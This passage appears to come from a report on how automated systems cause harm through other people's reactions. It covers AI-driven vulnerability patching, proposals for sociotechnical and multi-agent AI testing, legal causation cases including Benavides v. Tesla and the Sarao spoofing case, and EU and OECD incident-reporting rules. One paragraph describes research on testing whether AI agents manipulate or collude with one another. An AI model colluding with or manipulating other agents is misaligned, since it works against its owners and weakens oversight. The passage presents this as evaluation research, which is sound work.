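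A cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause. If outages this prominent happened independently and averaged two a week, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. The true rate may be quite different, but anyone arguing from the cluster needs to estimate it.

Better evidence would have to cover each link in the chain:

- **From the patch to the outage:** The NSA's engineers could install the same patch on a copy of the network and see whether it fails again, then repeat the test without the patch.
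- **From the hurry to the outage:** Investigators could check whether staff skipped tests that they would normally have run, and whether those tests would have caught the problem.
- **From AI to the hurry:** They would also need to estimate when people would have found the flaw without AI. If hackers had found it first, the NSA might have had to patch in an even greater rush.

Researchers could look for a wider pattern by comparing outages before and after the PHP warning at organisations that use PHP and at similar ones that don't. A larger rise among PHP users would suggest that the warning and the patching it prompted caused some of the outages. Comparing organisations that patched quickly with those that patched slowly would be less reliable, because the quick ones may also have better engineers.

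The total effect of using AI to find security flaws includes the break-ins that patches prevent. Prevented break-ins are much harder to see than an outage, so public debate will probably give them too little weight.

### Proposals for testing people and wider systems

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose testing AI at three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. Their examples of harm include the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved share prices in 2023. A capability test could show whether a model will produce such an image, and an experiment with people could measure how many believe it. Neither would show whether enough traders would sell at once to move the market, because that depends on how traders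 react to one another.

Weidinger and colleagues took their idea from safety engineering, where specialists learned that checking each part of a complex machine separately can miss dangers that arise when the parts and their operators interact. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available tests and found that few covered human interaction or wider effects.

Ibrahim and colleagues object that most safety tests examine single replies, treat all users as alike and judge the model's words instead of their effect on people. For instance, a tester can identify manipulative language in a reply, but has to study the user to learn whether it changed a decision. They recommend first identifying what users are trying to do, then deciding which effects on people to measure, and then choosing whether to study volunteers, chat logs or simulated users.

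Ibrahim and colleagues' measures include how often people follow the model's suggestions and how their beliefs change. Most of these measures concern the user, but the researchers' categories of harm include harm to other people, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects after trusting a model's biased judgement. A test of that case would need to record the employer's decision as well as the model's advice. The researchers also accept that controlled studies of individuals can miss changes in whole institutions.

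Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that developers test AI agents in isolation although the agents will soon interact, and that the usual security tests assume an attack by a malicious person, not by another AI agent. Making each agent loyal to its owner wouldn't solve this, because owners can have conflicting interests. They want tests of whether agents manipulate one another or collude, more open-ended simulations, and studies of how well these tests and simulations predict real behaviour.

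Researchers are still working out which chains of events are dangerous enough to test. The tests would also require rival companies to run their agents together, which the companies may resist for commercial reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help by coordinating the tests through their AI safety institutes.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, have been slow to cover how other people and systems react to the models. Weidinger and colleagues attributed the shortage of such tests in 2023 partly to what developers chose to publish. Some developers have since run trials with people. Hong and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial as one of the earlier hands-on laboratory studies, which they describe as rare and either very small or short.

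The thresholds companies use still mostly concern ability. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. The rating is useful before release, but a card can include it without estimating how many attacks defenders would stop or what stopping them would cost.

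Hammond and colleagues also recommend documenting which products and services depend on which models. A system card with this information would at least help outsiders see who might have to react when a model fails.

### How to add reactions to a test

Suppose a company's model finds flaws in software and warns the people who run it. The company wants to know whether urgent warnings lead to outages. It could find out in four steps:

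1. **Name the responders.** The main ones are the teams that install patches. Hackers are responders too, since a public warning may tell them where to look.
2. **Vary the model's action.** Give each team a copy of the same network. Randomly send half the teams a warning to patch within a day, and the rest a warning to test the patch first and install it within two weeks.
3. **Record the reactions and the harm.** Note when each team patches and which checks it skips, then count the outages and any break-ins by a simulated attacker.
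4. **Compare with a baseline.** The slower warning serves as the baseline here. A third group could receive a warning written by a human expert, to show whether the model does better or worse than current practice.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers and 40 teams in each group:

| | Urgent warning | Slower warning |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with an outage | 12 | 4 |
| Teams with a break-in | 2 | 9 |

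The urgent warning triples the number of outages but prevents seven break-ins. Which warning is better depends on how much harm each event does, so the company should publish both rows. The estimates would also be rough, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on the 20-point increase in the share of teams with an outage. Both warnings would get full marks on a test that scored only whether the model described the flaw correctly.

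The company should randomise whole teams, not individual engineers, for the same reason that a robotaxi company should randomise whole cities. It should also keep the teams apart during the test, unless it wants to measure how one team's outage affects another.

Few companies could afford this for every new model. As with the crisis experiments, they could use simulated teams to find the cases worth testing with real teams. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that once an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, testers can look for that behaviour with a cheap fixed test. If urgent wording caused the extra outages, for example, the company could check each new version for it. The company would still have to repeat the full experiment occasionally, because engineers who receive urgent warnings every day may start to ignore them.

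## How courts and regulators assign responsibility

If the cyclist in the opening example sued the driverless car's operator, a court would have to decide whether the operator should pay for an injury that another driver's van caused. Under US and English negligence law, the cyclist would generally have to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care, that this failure was a cause in fact of the injury, and that an injury of this kind was foreseeable. The operator might still avoid liability if the van driver's swerve was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation between the braking and the injury.

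### Cause in fact and foreseeability

A cause in fact is usually a but-for cause, so the court asks whether the van would still have hit the cyclist if the car had braked gently. The cyclist only has to show that it probably would not have. Figures for a whole fleet can help show this. In the earlier braking example with invented numbers, crashes between other vehicles rose from 1 per 1,000 sightings after gentle braking to 10 after hard braking, so at least nine in ten of the crashes after hard braking would not have happened otherwise. If crashes had risen only from 6 to 10, the minimum would be four in ten, and the cyclist would need evidence about this particular van driver, such as a video.

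The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the injury, as when two drivers each do something that alone would have made a van swerve. Courts then often ask whether each driver's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the injury, which lets them hold both liable.

Foreseeability is usually easier to prove. The operator only has to foresee that sudden braking could make a following driver swerve into someone, not the plastic bag or the cyclist.

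### When someone else's act breaks the chain

The classic case on intervening acts is *Scott v Shepherd*, an English case from 1773. Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset, where it landed on a gingerbread seller's stall. A bystander called Willis threw it away to protect himself and the stall's owner. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who threw it again. It then hit Scott in the face and exploded, and he lost an eye.

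Most of the judges held Shepherd liable. According to Casebriefs, they reasoned that Willis and Ryal acted from necessity to protect themselves, so their throws merely continued Shepherd's. William Blackstone dissented because Scott had sued for trespass, which required an immediate injury. He thought Shepherd's act was complete when the squib first landed, and Scott's injury was only a consequence of it. His distinction resembles the one between direct harm and harm through reaction, although he was arguing about which kind of lawsuit Scott should have brought.

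H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known explanation of such results in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is voluntary, meaning free, deliberate and informed. An act isn't voluntary in this sense if the person was acting in self-defence, under duress, by reflex or without knowing the relevant facts. A van driver therefore breaks the chain by deliberately driving at the cyclist out of anger at the delay, but not by swerving on instinct.

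Hart and Honoré's account is harder to apply to responders such as governments and trading programs. A government that retaliates after three days of debate acts deliberately, but it may also be defending itself. A trading program can't act freely, and its owner chose its rules months earlier without knowing about the sale that would trigger it. Hart and Honoré were writing about people, and their account doesn't settle whether a court should look at the program's reaction or the owner's earlier choice.

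An American case depended on the same distinction between careless and deliberate acts. In Open Casebook's *Watson v. Ky. & Ind. Bridge & Ry. Co.*, a derailed railway tank car spilled gasoline into a street, and Charles Duerr threw a match into it. He said he had just lit a cigar and hadn't noticed the gasoline, but other evidence suggested that he meant to ignite it. Kentucky's highest court held in 1910 that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, even though the spill made the same difference to the harm in both cases.

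Courts sometimes hold one party responsible for harm that another deliberately causes. In a 1999 case, a prisoner whom the London police knew to be at risk of suicide had hanged himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against it, but halved the damages because he shared responsibility. By the same logic, a company that must design its product to discourage a certain misuse can't easily argue that this misuse breaks the chain.

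### When the first vehicle touched nobody

The van driver would probably rely on the sudden-emergency rule. Under this rule, a person who faces unexpected danger only has to act as a reasonable person would in that emergency, even if a calmer choice would have been better. The rule doesn't protect drivers who helped create the emergency, so it would be little help to one who was following too closely. Courts in some US states no longer give juries a separate instruction on it, because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already depends on the circumstances.

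*Tutrani v. County of Suffolk* arose from a crash on a busy expressway. A police officer slowed abruptly from about 40 mph almost to a standstill while changing lanes. Christine Tutrani, who was driving behind him, stopped without touching the police car, but another car then hit hers from behind. In 2008, New York's highest court held that the officer's braking could be a legal cause of the crash because it had set off a foreseeable chain of events, and that the last driver's failure to stop in time did not break that chain.

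A crash count that requires contact would have attributed no crash to the officer's car. The reasoning would also apply to a robotaxi that braked the same way, at least if its braking was careless.

It fits less well when the danger lasts longer. In the 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, an SUV hit a pickup truck while driving around a Waymo that had been stopped on the freeway for more than two minutes. Waymo could argue that the SUV driver had time to look and chose a dangerous moment. The truck's occupants could reply that if drivers have to go around a car stopped on a freeway, one of them will sooner or later misjudge it. The occupants' argument seems stronger, since this danger is the main reason not to stop there.

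Proof is often the bigger obstacle. When a car causes a crash without being hit and drives away, nobody may know who owned it. US drivers can buy insurance against injuries by unidentified vehicles, but New York and California require physical contact for such claims, mainly to stop people from blaming an invented car for their own mistakes. A driver who swerves into a lamp post to avoid a real car may therefore get nothing. A robotaxi's recordings could supply the missing proof if a court orders their release.

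When a court finds several parties responsible, it usually divides the fault among them. Suppose a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the robotaxi's operator and 70% to the van driver, and the cyclist's losses are $1 million. Where each party pays only its own share, the operator owes $300,000. In places with joint liability, the cyclist can collect the full $1 million from the operator, which must then try to recover $700,000 from the van driver.

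The rules are harsher when the responder is also the victim. If the van driver were injured and sued the operator, courts in some states would reduce the damages by 70%, but courts in most states would award nothing because the driver was mostly at fault.

### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is an important recent case about a person's reaction to an automated system. Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car within its lane and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, overriding the system's limit of 45, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck a young couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

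Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot's design encouraged McGee to look away. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed the case to go to trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). According to the order, Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch Autopilot on elsewhere. The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months McGee owned it. A strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

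McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that watching the road was his job and that he could have prevented the crash, but he also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he said, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admission didn't make him the only cause of the crash. Under Florida law, a defect has to be a substantial factor in the injury, but it doesn't have to be the main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. McGee's reliance on Autopilot was therefore part of the chain of causation from the design to the crash.

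The plaintiffs' case was weakest on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that she would be speculating if she said he would have left his phone alone. Judge Bloom replied that, to get to trial, the plaintiffs didn't have to rule out with certainty that his phone would have distracted him anyway.

At the trial, Tesla's lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and concluded that the dropped phone was the only cause. Those trips are good evidence that the phone made a difference, but they don't rule out Autopilot as a cause too, because a crash can have two but-for causes. A fairer test would compare drivers who drop their phones with Autopilot on to drivers who drop them with it off.

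In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the couple's losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled separately. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that this was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash. In 2023, after Tesla won two other Autopilot trials, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Carrier Management that juries still held the human driver ultimately responsible.

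The jury gave one percentage for everything, so the 33% doesn't measure how much harm came through McGee's reliance on Autopilot. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm, since it had detected the parked SUV and a pedestrian. That failure was the car's own, and it could have contributed to the crash whatever had made McGee look away.

It also mattered a great deal that the victims were not the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, even if Autopilot had contributed in the same way.

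### Tesla's defence and the appeal

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds, so in Tesla's view he was driving the car himself. Tesla also argued that better warnings would not have helped because he had never read the manual. Florida courts generally accept that argument, except when the maker's fault keeps the user from reading the warning. The plaintiffs said Tesla's electronic manual was hard to access.

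The ruling on the same motion shows how precisely a court may trace what influenced someone's behaviour. Judge Bloom let the jury hear some of Elon Musk's general claims about Autopilot because they could help show what ordinary buyers expected. But she ruled that the claims could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and so they could not have contributed to the crash.

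Tesla also cited harm through other drivers' reactions in its defence. It said it had limited automatic braking to hazards in the car's lane because a car that reacted to objects beside the road would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* makes the same point. One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, so a comparison of the designs should include rear-end crashes.

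Studies of automatic braking suggest that the danger is real, but neither document estimates how many such crashes wider braking would cause or prevent. The argument also doesn't apply to the other complaints against Tesla, because restricting Autopilot to suitable roads or checking more carefully that the driver is watching wouldn't make the car brake for phantom hazards.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

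A manufacturer may also face a jury for leaving out technology. In 2025 a California appeals court revived a lawsuit against Daimler Trucks, which had sold a heavy truck without an optional collision-avoidance system. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) describes proximate cause as one of the case's two main issues.

### Spoofing and Navinder Sarao

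In the cases so far, someone had to suffer harm before anyone could sue, but US law on spoofing does not require harm. It bans placing an order in a futures market with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade against it. Spoofers usually do this to make other traders react.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 E-mini contracts cheaply. He places orders to sell 2,000 contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign that the price will soon fall and lower their own prices. He buys the 100 contracts half a point cheaper, saving $2,500, and cancels the sell orders. The people who sold to him lost money because they or others reacted to orders he never meant to have filled.

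Under the US ban on spoofing, a trader commits the offence by placing orders he intends to cancel before they are filled. Prosecutors must prove that intention, but they don't have to show that anyone reacted to the orders, so they needn't establish what other traders would have done without them. In the first criminal trial under the ban, in 2015, the man who had written Michael Coscia's trading program testified that Coscia wanted it to work like a decoy. That kind of evidence may not exist for a learning program that discovers spoofing by itself. EU law may suit such a case better, because its definition of market manipulation covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended.

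In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, and said his fake orders had contributed to the flash crash of May 2010. They said that on the day of the crash his program kept up sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, on top of the four months he had already spent in a British prison.

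Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much he contributed to the crash. A large and persistent imbalance of orders could plausibly have scared off buyers in a market that was already short of them. But he switched the program off several minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues also doubted that he caused the crash.

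The other days are weaker evidence than they look, for the same reason as McGee's earlier trips through the junction. They show that spoofing alone wasn't enough to cause a crash, but it may still have mattered on a day when a fund was also selling 75,000 contracts. The timing is a better argument for Sarao, although buyers he had already driven away might not have returned at once. He probably had some effect on prices that afternoon, but there is little evidence that the crash would not have happened without him.

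### What regulators want companies to report

Regulators who collect incident reports need less proof than a court, since they are looking for problems to investigate. Both main international definitions of an incident explicitly include indirect harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar definition of an "AI incident" in 2024. It also covers indirect harm, but the harm doesn't have to be serious.

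The OECD definition includes harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so it clearly covers harm caused when a car brakes as its designers intended and makes a van swerve. The EU's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" is less clear about such cases. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would include a near miss by the van. The EU's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover near misses.

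Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected link is enough. The Commission's draft guidance uses what amounts to a but-for test, based on whether the harm would have occurred "in its concrete form" without the incident. That wording helps when a van swerves to avoid one car and crashes, but would have swerved for a second car a moment later anyway, because the later crash would have been slightly different. The test still doesn't resolve cases where two cars acted at the same moment and either would have been enough to cause the crash.

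The rules therefore ask for very different kinds of link:

| Rule | Link required |
|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | The automated vehicle contributed, or someone alleges that it did |
| OECD definition of an AI incident | The system led to harm directly or indirectly, with no set standard of proof |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Negligence and product liability | The defendant's conduct or product was probably a cause, and the harm was foreseeable |
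| US ban on spoofing | None, but the trader must have intended to cancel |

The EU definition is broad, but the duty to report is much narrower. That duty probably wouldn't apply to any of the three opening examples. Separate vehicle-approval laws cover driverless cars, share trading isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have their own duty to report serious incidents, which could cover some of the cases the first duty doesn't.

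### Where legal and causal answers differ

An action can make a large difference without making anyone liable. If the driverless car brakes hard for a child, its operator has probably done nothing wrong, even though the van would otherwise have stayed in its lane. The mutual fund's sale in 2010 probably started the flash crash, but selling shares or futures quickly is generally legal. The German petrol stations' pricing software is a harder case. It seems to have raised margins where two rival stations both used it, but US and European competition law doesn't ordinarily forbid rivals to follow each other's prices if they have no agreement or other contact about it.

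People can be liable even if the same harm would have happened without their action, as when two careless drivers each do enough to make a van swerve. A trader who spoofs, or places orders he intends to cancel before they are filled, commits an offence even if every other trader ignores those orders.

Damages are a poor measure of how much harm a system caused, even when a court finds that it caused some. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for the Key Largo crash, but if Autopilot's design was a but-for cause, a better design would have prevented all of the harm. Tesla's $243 million bill is also nearly twice what the jury thought the couple had lost, because most of it is punitive damages. A researcher who added up such verdicts to estimate the harm AI systems cause would be counting fault, punishment and the lawyers' skill along with the injuries.
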